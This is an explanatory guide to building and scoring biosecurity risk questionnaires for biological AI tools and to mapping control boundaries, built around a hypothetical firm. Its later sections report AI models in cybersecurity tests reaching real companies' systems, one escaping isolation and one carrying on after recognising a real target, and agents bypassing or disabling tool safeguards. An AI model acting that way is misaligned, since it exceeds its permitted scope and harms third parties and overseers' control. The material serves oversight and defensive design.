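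Two large collections of AI risk questions come from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) condensed 382 questions from five well-known frameworks to 293. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number to 245, even after adding 10 questions to cover the European Union's AI Act and 22 to cover an ISO/IEC standard on managing AI.

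Few people will answer 245 questions carefully in one sitting, so both question banks sort them into three levels. Level 1 has broad questions for executives, level 2 has more specific ones for managers, and level 3 has detailed ones for the people who do the technical work. On explainability, for example, executives say whether all users can understand what the system produces, managers say whether the team designed the system with this in mind from the start, and developers say whether they looked for the simplest model that would work. *QB4AIRA* adds a decision tree, in which the assessor asks the top question in a category and then either works through the detailed ones beneath it or moves on to the next category.

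The CSIRO researchers tested their questions on eight research projects in 2023. They chose 24 to 40 questions, three to five for each of eight ethical principles, and interviewed each team for an hour and a half. A few months later they went back with level-3 questions about the risks they had found. Until the interviewers raised the subject, the leader of a drug discovery project had not considered the risks in agreements with outside universities over who owned the chemical formulas in their repositories.

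Some teams also felt that there were too many questions to answer as thoroughly as needed, and some questions came too early, since a team that has just started cannot say how accurate its model will be. Lee and colleagues responded by linking each question to a stage of development. They suggest that the whole question bank may be useful for systems on which lives depend, and that a subset could be enough for systems with less at stake. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the three levels uncovered more than an ordinary conversation with an experienced colleague would have.

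For a high-consequence system, a serious drawback of working down from the top is that a reassuring answer can end the questioning too early. If an executive says that Tarnside controls access to its models, an assessor who is short of time will accept this and never reach the level-3 question about which contractors have accounts. It is safer to set the depth of questioning according to the system's risk, before anyone answers.

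Chan and colleagues base their risk tiers on the interaction between a model's capability, its accessibility and the possible consequences, rather than on capability alone. By that reasoning, a protein model that anyone can pay to use should get a longer questionnaire than the same model available only to twelve laboratories the company has checked. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, the Global Risk Index also considers the technology's maturity.

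*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. Developers would review the risks and benefits of a biological AI model before training it if they can reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern" or plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Hanke and colleagues try to keep these triggers narrow because most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, and they don't want to delay harmless work. Tarnside could use the same triggers to choose between a short form and a long one.

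### Choose the biological topics

Capabilities of concern are things an AI model can do that could contribute to large-scale biological harm. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) groups them into seven categories taken from older rules for laboratory research. The categories include changes to how a pathogen spreads, which hosts it can infect and whether treatments still work against it. For each one, the paper gives examples of AI capabilities that could make such work faster or easier. When the peer-reviewed version appeared in May 2025, researchers had fully realised and validated only one of the examples. The list was therefore mostly a warning about what to look for, and anyone who uses it now should check which examples have since become real.

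Lists of named pathogens are easier to apply, because a pathogen is either on the list or it isn't. But Pannu and colleagues worry that such lists create a false sense of security and are poorly suited to new technology. They still consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms. Tarnside needs questions about capabilities for its two AI systems and a list of prohibited organisms and sequences for the laboratory, which handles physical material.

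Hanke and colleagues point out that developers often build biological models for a specific purpose, which they know from the beginning. A team that sets out to predict how mutations affect a virus should assume that it will succeed. It is much harder to predict what a foundation model, a broad model that others can adapt to many tasks, will be able to do.

A question about training data is more factual. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by how much they could contribute to capabilities of concern. The table gives a shortened version.

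| Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything outside the other four levels, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | Data from which a model could learn general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans |
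| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced harmful traits, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

BDL-0 data would remain unrestricted, and controls would become stricter with each level. For the highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, where approved researchers run their code on the data and take away only checked results. The levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. Questionnaire writers should explain this, because a biologist who sees "level 3" will think of a laboratory with special ventilation.

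Some evidence suggests that training data are a reasonable guide to a model's capability. When the developers of two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But the BDL scheme also assumes that data on what a virus does are more worrying than its bare genetic sequence, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They describe the scheme's levels as preliminary.

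The data trigger might also cover more models than Hanke and colleagues expect. They would review any model trained on data at BDL-1 or above, and BDL-1 can include ordinary protein sequences from viruses that infect animals or plants. A general protein model may well have been trained on some of these unless its developers removed them. Tarnside's developers did not, so the company has to fill in the long form. That seems right for a company connected to a robotic laboratory, but the form would be a heavy burden for a student with a small model of plant viruses.

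The biosecurity appendix to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is a good source for topics beyond capabilities and data. It lists information that developers could report to governments, and some of it also to other developers and independent experts. The items include who took part in the safety tests and what tools the model had, what the developer knows about users who want sensitive capabilities, and what it does when a user breaks the rules.

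Questionnaire writers can easily forget the risks that remain after a safeguard is in place or that the safeguard itself creates. Only two of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues studied covered these risks, and both did so briefly. For example, if Tarnside keeps every request that its filter blocks, it will gradually collect its customers' most dangerous ideas, so the questionnaire should include a question about who can read them.

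The questionnaire can create the same kind of risk. Himmel warns scientists not to produce "blueprints for misuse" while documenting their concerns, and advises them to store the record securely. Tarnside's form should therefore cover whether evaluators tested a capability and where the results are, but never how someone would use the capability to cause harm.

Tarnside uses 24 questions in six groups of four: capability tests, training data and weights, customer access, monitoring of use, incident response, and the hand-over of designs to the laboratory.

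### Word each question so that somebody can check the answer

Himmel compares two published sets of questions on misuse. The European Commission's questions for grant applicants are very general because they have to work for every kind of research. The Dutch Dual-Use Quickscan is more specific, which Himmel considers a drawback for a universal toolkit. A company writing a form for itself doesn't need universal questions, so it can make them as specific as it likes.

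The table shows three vague questions and how Tarnside might rewrite them. The first comes from an EU checklist by way of *QB4AIRA*, and the second from the European Commission's list. Pannu and colleagues criticise the third as ambiguous and too narrow.

| Vague question | Problem | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you establish measures that can ensure traceability?" | Any log at all would justify a "yes" | Pick ten designs that the laboratory made last month. Can a reviewer find the customer account and model version behind each one within an hour? |
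| "Could they serve any purposes other than the intended ones?" | For almost anything in biology, the answer is yes | For each use that the customer terms forbid, which alert would reveal it, and when did staff last test that alert? |
| Does the tool increase the risk of "bioweapons planning"? | Nobody has defined planning or said how large an increase matters | Which capabilities of concern did evaluators test in the current version, and what result, written down beforehand, would have stopped its release? |

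The new versions are longer and less elegant, but two people who disagree about an answer can now settle it by checking the records. They are also harder to answer from memory. An engineer can say yes to the first vague question without checking anything, but she has to open the logs to answer the testable version.

The third question includes the words "written down beforehand" because Pannu and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds in advance and link them to specific actions. They cite an early example from Anthropic, which had to discuss the result with experts if people below expert level answered advanced weapons-related questions more than 25% more accurately with the model than with Google alone. The threshold is now out of date, but its form is still worth copying because it includes a test, a comparison, a number and a consequence.

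A question should also cover only one thing. *QB4AIRA* includes a question about whether a developer has measures to ensure that its data are "comprehensive and up to date". A developer with complete but old data cannot give a truthful yes or no. Words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "ensure" also cause trouble, since each respondent will apply its own standard.

### Decide what counts as evidence

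Most questions in the CSIRO banks have yes or no answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can encourage a "checkbox mentality", in which people produce poor documents just to tick the box. In a later project for investors, they attached a measurement to each of 42 questions. For example, a company that claimed to have defined its AI responsibilities had to give the percentage of roles it had defined.

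Measures need as much care as questions. One of the investors' measures was the number of AI incidents a company had reported externally. A company that reports none may have had no incidents or may have kept quiet about them, and a company that reports its incidents honestly will look worse than either. It would be better to ask for the number of incidents in the company's internal log and the share it reported externally.

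*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a stricter method. Its outside assessors score AI developers' published safety policies and print the passages that support each score, or "No relevant quotes found" where they found nothing. Tarnside could do the same with a required evidence column. Entering "none" is embarrassing, but it lets readers see that the evidence is missing.

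The company should decide what evidence each question requires before it sees any answers. Otherwise people will search their files for something that fits, such as a three-year-old policy, and offer it as proof of current practice. For the question about contractors' accounts, Tarnside might require an access list exported within the last 30 days, because a policy that restricts access shows only what the company intended.

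### Choose the respondents

In the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues studied, the people who set AI policy usually assessed the people who build the systems. The frameworks often left out others with useful knowledge. Only three considered those who buy AI systems or services, and only one, from the Dutch government, specified who should answer at each stage.

Himmel would include everyone who works directly on the project, the person who supervises it, and compliance and safety staff. This leaves out purchasing, which matters at Tarnside because the manager who negotiated the contract with the laboratory may be the only employee who knows what the laboratory agreed to check. She is unlikely to receive a questionnaire about AI safety unless somebody thinks to include her.

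The CSIRO trial may overstate how easily respondents can answer the questions. Its interviewees led small research teams and knew their projects well enough to answer questions at all three levels. Lee and colleagues expect this to be less common in commercial projects, where people may know only their own part. Tarnside should therefore assign each question to a named person. It should also let respondents write "I don't know", which is more useful than a guess.

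#### Do two people give the same answers?

A simple way to test a questionnaire is to have two people answer it separately. For example, Tarnside's head of security and its lead scientist could each answer the 24 questions, marking each control "yes" if it is fully in place and "no" if it is not.

| | Scientist: yes | Scientist: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Head of security: yes** | 16 | 2 |
| **Head of security: no** | 2 | 4 |

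They agree on 20 of 24 questions, or 83%. This sounds impressive, but both of them say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each respondent says yes to 18 questions, or 75%, and no to the other 25%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and both would say no 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 62.5%, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.56. The two respondents achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. By common rules of thumb, this is moderate agreement.

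With only 24 questions, the figure is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.95, so Tarnside should give little weight to a change from 0.56 to 0.65 the following year. Kappa also measures only whether the respondents agree. If both wrongly believe that the laboratory screens every order, their answers will still count as agreement.

Tarnside can learn more from the four disagreements than from the statistic. Perhaps the scientist counted a control that exists only in the test version of the agent, or the two understood "customer" differently. If the wording caused the disagreement, Tarnside should rewrite the question before it scores any answers.

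### Score the answers

Tarnside gives 2 points for a control that is fully in place, 1 for one that is partly in place, and 0 if there is none or nobody knows. The two respondents discuss the four questions they disagreed on, all in the first five groups, and agree on 2 points for three of them and 1 point for the other. Both had answered no to the four laboratory questions, two of which earn 1 point and two of which earn 0.

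These points measure controls, whereas the score from Himmel's toolkit measures the potential for misuse, based on factors such as how accessible something is to malicious people and how much harm it could do. Tarnside should keep the two kinds of score separate, because a combined total would go up both when the controls improve and when the model becomes more dangerous.

The middle column shows the score based only on the respondents' answers. In the right-hand column, nine of the full-mark answers count as zero because a colleague looked for evidence to support them and found none.

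| Group | Score as answered | Score with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Training data and weights | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Customer access | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Monitoring of use | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Incident response | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hand-over to the laboratory | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| **Total** | **41 of 48 (85%)** | **23 of 48 (48%)** |

#### Why a total needs a floor

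Tarnside scores 85% based on its respondents' answers. But the company has almost no controls over the hand-over to the laboratory, and the decision is whether the agent may make that hand-over by itself. With six equal groups, a company could score zero in one and still reach 83%.

A floor rule prevents this by requiring a minimum score in every group. Tarnside sets the floor at 50%, or 4 of 8 points. The first five groups pass, with 39 of 40 points between them, but the laboratory group fails with 25%, so a scientist must keep approving the orders. The Dutch Self-scan Toolkit is stricter because its overall score is its lowest pillar score.

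The 50% floor is arbitrary, and a company may be tempted to choose one it knows it can clear, so it should fix the number before anyone answers. A floor also won't catch a single bad answer in an otherwise good group. If the one unsupported answer under customer access concerns identity checks, 6 of 8 is too generous. Tarnside could require full marks on a few questions, regardless of the group's total.

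#### What the evidence discount reveals

Counting nine answers as zero lowers the total from 85% to 48%. Monitoring of use now falls below the floor as well, and two more groups only just pass. Both columns are worth keeping because the two failing groups need different fixes. The company may only have to start keeping records to fix monitoring, but it has to create laboratory controls that nobody claims to have.

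#### Weights are a poor substitute

Some scorers give important questions more weight. In one example from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the assessors score a developer's method for modelling risks. A precise description of the method counts for 70% of the score, and two other criteria count for 15% each. The developer gets 0% on the first two criteria and 10% on the third, for a weighted score of 1.5%, which appears in the results as 2%.

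Weights usefully make the scorer's priorities explicit, but they do little to stop strong groups from hiding a weak one in the total. If Tarnside counted the laboratory group double, its total based on the respondents' own answers would fall only from 85% to 77%. The total would drop below 50% only if the group counted for more than nine times as much as each of the others. With a weight that large, the company might as well have a floor, which is easier to explain.

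#### "Not applicable"

Some questions don't apply to every company. A company that never handles physical samples can't say how it stores them, and giving it zero on that question would be unfair. The usual solution is to leave the question out of both the company's score and the maximum possible score.

This makes it easy to cheat, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose somebody at Tarnside argues that two of the laboratory questions concern another firm's business and changes their zeros to "not applicable". Without any change in controls, the group now has 2 of 4 points and passes the floor, and the total based on the respondents' word rises to 41 of 44, or 93%.

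Anyone who answers "not applicable" should give a written reason and get a second person's agreement, and the number of such answers should appear beside the score. "Somebody else does it" is never a sufficient reason. If the laboratory is responsible for a control, the question applies and the laboratory has to provide the evidence. Respondents should not use "not applicable" to mean "I don't know", which scores zero until somebody finds out.

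### Answers written to please the scorer

Kolt and colleagues expect some developers to report inaccurate or incomplete information, whether by accident or on purpose. They also note that a developer required to disclose its test results may choose to test less rigorously so that it has less to disclose. A questionnaire that rewards a clean record can have the same effect. If Tarnside loses points for every worrying result, its evaluation team will learn to test less thoroughly. The questionnaire should award points for thorough testing, and the results should feed into the separate assessment of danger.

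Respondents usually produce flattering answers without lying, by describing the policy instead of the practice or by answering for the part of the system that works best. A scorer can make such answers less rewarding by marking the evidence and ignoring the prose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* did roughly this when it gave a developer 10% on one criterion for writing that it prioritised capabilities according to their "potential impact" without explaining how it weighed severity and probability.

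Automatic scoring is of limited help. Two of the frameworks in the study by Xia and colleagues, an EU checklist and a Canadian government tool, calculate their results from the answers. This stops an assessor from being lenient with a friend, but it also lets a respondent try different answers and see how the score changes.

It helps to include questions that are hard to answer flatteringly, such as "When did this control last fail, and how did you find out?" A blank answer suggests that the control is either extraordinarily reliable or unmonitored. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some shared reports, giving developers legal protection for what they disclose, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Inside a company, the equivalent would be for managers to promise that nobody will suffer for admitting a gap, and to keep that promise.

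Tarnside can publish its scoring rules and keep only the sample secret. Keeping the rules secret would make gaming harder, but respondents can't fix a weakness if they don't know what a good answer looks like. Everyone may know that a reviewer will trace ten designs back to their customers, as long as nobody knows which ten until the day of the check.

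## Finding where controls begin and end

Tarnside's lowest-scoring group is the hand-over to the laboratory, but the scores don't show which orders could go through unchecked or who should have stopped them. To find that out, the company needs to map its control boundaries. Gaps tend to appear where work passes from one team or firm to another, because each side can reasonably assume that the other is checking.

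### Drawing the map

A small company can draw a first version on a whiteboard:

1. List every component of the system, including those that other firms run.
2. Beside each component, write the controls that apply to it and where each control stops.
3. Draw an arrow wherever data, instructions or people can pass from one component to another. Each arrow is a crossing point.
4. For each crossing point, name the person who would notice if something passed that shouldn't.

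The arrows should show anything that can happen, even if it isn't part of the usual procedure. If an agent has a working account on a laboratory's ordering system, there should be an arrow from the agent to the laboratory, even if the agent has never placed an order. Account lists, network settings and invoices are better sources than memory, since people tend to remember the route that work normally takes.

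Tarnside's map, written out as a table, looks like this:

| Component | Controls that cover it | Where the cover stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only six engineers can copy them | The cloud host keeps backups that nobody at Tarnside has asked about |
| Training data | Only the modelling team can open the main store | Modellers have made working copies for experiments |
| API | An identity check on customers and a filter on their requests | A customer can pass its access key to somebody else |
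| Agent | The same identity check, and a filter on the customer's message | Nothing examines the steps the agent takes after the message |
| Tools the agent can call | The protein model limits what each customer may request | The agent uses its own account, to which these limits don't apply |
| Logs | Only the security team can read them | They contain customers' messages but not the agent's calls to its tools |
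| Laboratory equipment | The laboratory checks that its robots can carry out each order | Nobody there considers what the protein does |
| Suppliers | Contracts on confidentiality and security | Nobody at Tarnside has checked whether the suppliers keep to them |

Most of the controls in the middle column work. The problem with the tools arose when engineers connected two systems that had each worked properly on its own. A customer who uses the API directly can request only the kinds of design that its contract allows. If the same customer asks the agent in ordinary English, the agent sends the request to the protein model from an account with full rights, and the model carries it out. Nobody at Tarnside decided to give that customer more access. The protein team would still truthfully say that its model enforces limits on every customer who connects to it directly.

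### Questioning each crossing

The next table covers six crossings that most companies of this kind will have. The tests use harmless requests and test accounts, so staff can run them without creating the risk they are checking for.

| Crossing | Question | Adequate answer | Warning sign | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Who can use the system without passing the identity check? | A list of every way in, with the check that applies to each | "All our customers come through the website" | Pick ten recent users from the usage records and find the check behind each one |
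| Agent to tool | Whose permissions apply when the agent calls a tool? | Those of the customer who made the request | The agent has one account with full rights | From a test account with limited rights, ask the agent for something harmless that the account may not have |
| Network access | Which addresses can the system reach? | A short list, with everything else blocked | "The agent knows it mustn't go online" | From inside the system, try to reach a company-owned address that isn't on the list |
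| Design to synthesis | Who decides that a design is safe to make, and can an order go ahead without that decision? | A named person or service, and an ordering system that rejects unapproved designs | Each firm names the other | Submit a harmless design that both firms have agreed to treat as prohibited |
| Contractors | Which outsiders can reach the weights, data or tools, and when does their access end? | A list of named people with end dates | A whole firm shares one account | Compare the live accounts with the contracts now in force |
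| Release of weights | Which controls would still work on a copy that a stranger runs? | Test results for the model without the company's filters and monitoring | The release plan relies on the terms of use | Have evaluators test the exact files the company intends to publish |

The test for user access starts from the usage records because the list of checked customers omits anyone who never went through the identity check. A reviewer who samples only that list will find a check for every name and miss anyone who gained access another way.

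Contractors who test the model need particular attention. Developers often give them a version without the usual safeguards so they can measure what the model can do. The controls around the test environment then have to provide the protection that the safeguards would otherwise help provide. A questionnaire that treats the testing firm like any other supplier with a confidentiality agreement will miss this.

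### How an agent moves the boundary

Before Tarnside built its agent, customers needed a fair amount of skill to get anything useful from the protein model. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents and biological tools lists what users of such tools often have to do: choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts, interpret the output and connect several tools into one workflow. This difficulty kept many people out, although nobody at Tarnside had designed it as a control and it appears on no list of safeguards. An agent can do much of this work for them, so more people can now use the protein model's capabilities even though the model and its filter have not changed.

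The evidence for this is still fairly thin. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. Choosing and starting a tool falls far short of designing something dangerous with it, and the researchers recommend targeted tests of the agents' design abilities. Tarnside can't settle the matter from the literature, so it will have to test its own combination.

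An agent can also weaken the controls inside a tool. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent experiments by RAND as evidence that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It adds that an agent might find a different tool for the same task, or approximate a restricted one from published papers and open-source software. If Tarnside's protein model refuses a request, an agent with internet access may therefore still complete the task another way. The form should ask whether the agent stops, reports the refusal or looks elsewhere when a tool refuses.

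Monitoring also has to cover more than messages when the system is an agent. A reviewer can usually judge a chatbot exchange by reading the question and the answer, but the Frontier Model Forum expects the relevant signs from an agent to appear across tool calls, code, data access and long sequences of steps. Tarnside's filter examines only the customer's first message, which made sense when there was nothing else to check.

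The brief concludes that no organisation can manage these risks alone, and that safeguards need coordination across the model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the infrastructure. This is surely right, though the brief comes from an industry body whose members would bear more responsibility if it were shared less widely. In a questionnaire, however, every partner could truthfully answer "We share responsibility with our partners" while nobody does the work, so the form should require the name of whoever is responsible for each check.

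### The check that neither firm owns

The map shows that the scientist approves Tarnside's orders on an internal form, while the agent has its own account on the laboratory's ordering system. Engineers created the account for a trial and never closed it. The agent has instructions to wait for approval, but the laboratory will accept an order from that account with or without it.

The approval also covers less than people thought. The scientist checks that the design matches the customer's request. She has always assumed that the laboratory looks for hazards because it handles the material. The laboratory checks that its robots can make the protein and assumes that Tarnside, which employs the biologists and knows the customers, has already looked for hazards. The manager who negotiated the contract finds a clause that commits both firms to follow "applicable biosecurity requirements" but doesn't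 specify who examines a design.

So the agent can send a design to the laboratory without passing a check that either firm owns, which is why the score is low. Neither firm would have found this gap by answering questions alone, because each could describe a real check and give a plausible reason to rely on the other firm. An easy way to find such gaps is to ask both firms separately, in writing, who decides that a design is safe to make.

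Tarnside knows who requested the protein and why, but the laboratory sees only an order from Tarnside, so even a conscientious laboratory could examine the design but not the customer. If the laboratory is to be responsible for the check, Tarnside will also have to tell it who the customer is and why they want the protein.

#### A real hand-over from an AI model to a laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model designed batches of experiments, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next of six rounds. The experiments produced a standard fluorescent protein. In the laboratory, people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

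In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe software that checked every experimental design before it ran. The check enforced rules on plate layout, control samples and permitted volumes, so that each experiment was properly specified and the robots could physically carry it out. This is a sound engineering control, but it does not address whether anyone ought to make the product.

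OpenAI and Ginkgo's experiment was benign, and OpenAI says that it assesses the biosecurity implications of such work under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. There was also a physical limit, because when GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, people decided which to buy and add to the list that the model could use. It would therefore be wrong to infer that the companies had no biosecurity check. But the case suggests a follow-up question for any firm that says it "validates" designs before they reach a laboratory: what does the validation reject? If it rejects only orders that the robots can't carry out, it belongs under reliability rather than biosecurity.

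OpenAI's post gives a total of 580 plates for the project and the paper gives 480, possibly because they cover different runs. Tarnside and its laboratory should be able to explain any such difference between their own records, because if Tarnside has no approval for an order the laboratory received, that order may have come through the agent's forgotten account.

#### How much the laboratory knows

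How much a laboratory knows about its customers' experiments depends on the type of laboratory. According to a 2019 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, scientists who outsource work to a traditional contract research firm have to tell it what experiments they want. A "cloud" laboratory rents out automated equipment that customers control remotely, and the provider may not know what they are doing with it. Some providers may have changed their practice since then, so Tarnside should ask its own supplier which description fits.

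Tarnside also can't assume that the law makes anyone responsible for the check. The Stockholm peace institute SIPRI (2025) describes cloud laboratories as a new kind of actor whose business model poses problems for export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad.

A third firm, the DNA supplier, may be involved without appearing in the contract. A laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes a protein in order to make it, and the supplier may screen orders for dangerous sequences. Tarnside's scientist and the laboratory might both be relying on this screening. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has reformulated, and that the tools need continual adaptation. That they may miss others is a reason to treat the supplier's screening as an extra layer and still have a check before the order goes out.

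### When the stated boundary is wrong

Tarnside's map shows only what people at Tarnside believe. In 2026, several leading AI developers discovered they had been wrong about a boundary. The cases below come from cybersecurity tests, which measure a model's ability to break into computer systems, and did not involve biology. All involved Irregular, an outside company that tests models for security risks.

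- Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines they were using did have it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- Meta did not intend its model to have internet access, but an error by Irregular provided it, as Reuters (2026) reported.
- The testers believed that the target in Google's exercise was a fictional company, but a real company had the same name and the model could reach it online, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

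In each case a model got into the systems of at least one real organisation. OpenAI has reported the same kind of fault. Tests that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models were supposed to be isolated from the internet but were not.

These are some of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, working with a specialist, so carelessness is probably too simple an explanation. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says that neither knew about the open connection. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic found all three in late July, when it reviewed its old tests after OpenAI disclosed a different breach. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. For about three months, an honest employee of Anthropic or Irregular could have signed a form saying that the tests were isolated.

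#### Test the boundary itself

Reading samples of the model's activity would have been a poor way to find the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and after hundreds of steps. If incidents occur independently at a rate *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

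If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an incident, a reviewer who reads 100 complete runs has about a 1% chance of seeing one. She would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic found a lower rate, with six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500.

The open connection was there whether or not a model used it, so someone could have checked for it before the exercise began by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet access path among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. Checking every path matters because a single blocked attempt shows only that one route was closed on that day.

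It is better to ask which addresses the system should be able to reach, and which it did reach when somebody last tried, than to ask only whether the test environment is isolated. Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet too, although Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off access entirely for the models it tests. Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each test's set-up and assumptions and agreeing them with its customers, and it recommends checking them again before every run.

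The two firms still describe the events differently. Irregular says the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario. Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. The firms may mean different things by "issue". Even so, a company that relies on a supplier's account of a boundary should expect such mismatches and ask for the configuration as well as the explanation.

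#### An instruction is not a boundary

Anthropic stated in its instructions to the model that there was no internet access. This was false, and it made things worse by leading the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Google also said that its model thought the sites were in scope for the test, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

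A company also cannot count on a model to notice the mistake and stop. One of Anthropic's older models carried on after recognising that its target was real. A newer one suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided it was not, and the most recent stopped. Google says its model stopped in all of Google's three cases. Anthropic warns that its incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

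Tarnside also relies only on an instruction to keep its agent from sending unapproved orders to the laboratory. The agent may well follow the instruction every time, but the form should record it as a control on the agent's behaviour and leave the technical barrier entry blank until the laboratory's system rejects unapproved orders.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often something similar would happen in biology, because a model in a hacking test has been told to look for a way in and an agent that designs proteins for customers has not. It is easier to imagine the organisational mistake happening at Tarnside. In the incidents, two competent firms shared a boundary, and each made an assumption about it that neither tested.

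### Publishing the weights

Suppose Tarnside's scientists want to publish the protein model so that universities can run it for free. The map would then need an arrow from the weights to everybody, and most of Tarnside's controls would no longer apply to them. The company could not check who was using a downloaded copy, filter the requests, see the results or close an account. Guerra has warned about this loss of control, and in an interview with RAND she also points out that others can customise such open-weight models for beneficial or harmful purposes.

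Some safeguards, such as a chatbot's trained refusals, are part of the model and stay with it wherever it is used, but they don't necessarily last. Guerra's team evaluated several open-weight models with capabilities comparable to those of leading closed models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". A protein-design model may have no refusals to remove, so its most important built-in safeguard is probably its developers' decision to leave certain data out of training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training by others may partly restore what the developers filtered out.

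Guerra adds that closed models can be tampered with too. If somebody gets around a filter on Tarnside's own server, the company can repair it or suspend the account, but it can't repair copies on other people's computers. It may also have little time to reverse a release. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on open-weight AI, found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. A specialised protein model would attract fewer people, but even a few downloads would put it beyond the company's control.

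Tarnside should therefore be wary of copying what other developers do before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most evaluation practice was built for closed models and does not account for the particular risks of open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the approaches they checked for, and most met none.

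Keeping the weights private may be among Tarnside's strongest controls, even if the company did it to protect its business. Guerra made a similar point to Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She said that many tools and data at drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, so access is already restricted, and that she is more concerned about open-source ones, including those from universities. The drawback of secrecy is that open models support research by people who can't afford commercial ones. Tarnside could keep the weights private and offer approved universities free use of the model on its own servers, though this would be a poor substitute for researchers who need to modify the model.

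### Boundaries that nobody asks about

A questionnaire finds only the boundaries that somebody thought to ask about. Irregular typically checks that the invented company names in its tests don't match real ones, but in this case the real domain was obscure and the check missed it. Few people writing a form about AI safety would have thought of a made-up name as a place where a boundary could be crossed. Adding the question now is easy and may prevent the same accident, but the next one will probably involve something else that seemed too minor to list.

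Boundaries also change during a project. In the fourth of the six rounds at Ginkgo's laboratory, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data analysis software. This helped the research, and there is no sign that it caused harm, but a map of the boundaries from the first round would have been wrong by the fourth. Tarnside should redraw its map whenever someone adds a tool, a supplier or a permission. Even then it will miss some changes made by outsiders, who can, for example, register a new website under a previously fictional name.

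Other boundaries fail even though they have been mapped. In the breach that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. Staff could have answered every question about the settings correctly, and an ordinary connection test might have passed too. Finding such a flaw takes people who try to break the boundary, and even they may miss it.

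The best way to find boundaries that people have merely forgotten is to use records that have nothing to do with the questionnaire. Tarnside can compare its map with a month of outgoing network connections and a year of invoices. Nobody has asked about any connection or supplier that isn't on the map. Someone from another team can also follow one real order from the customer's first message to the finished protein, asking at each stage who handled it and where it went next. At Tarnside, this might turn up a second laboratory that takes the first one's overflow in busy months. Staff would have left it out not to hide it, but because the question was about "the laboratory" and everyone answered for the one they knew.

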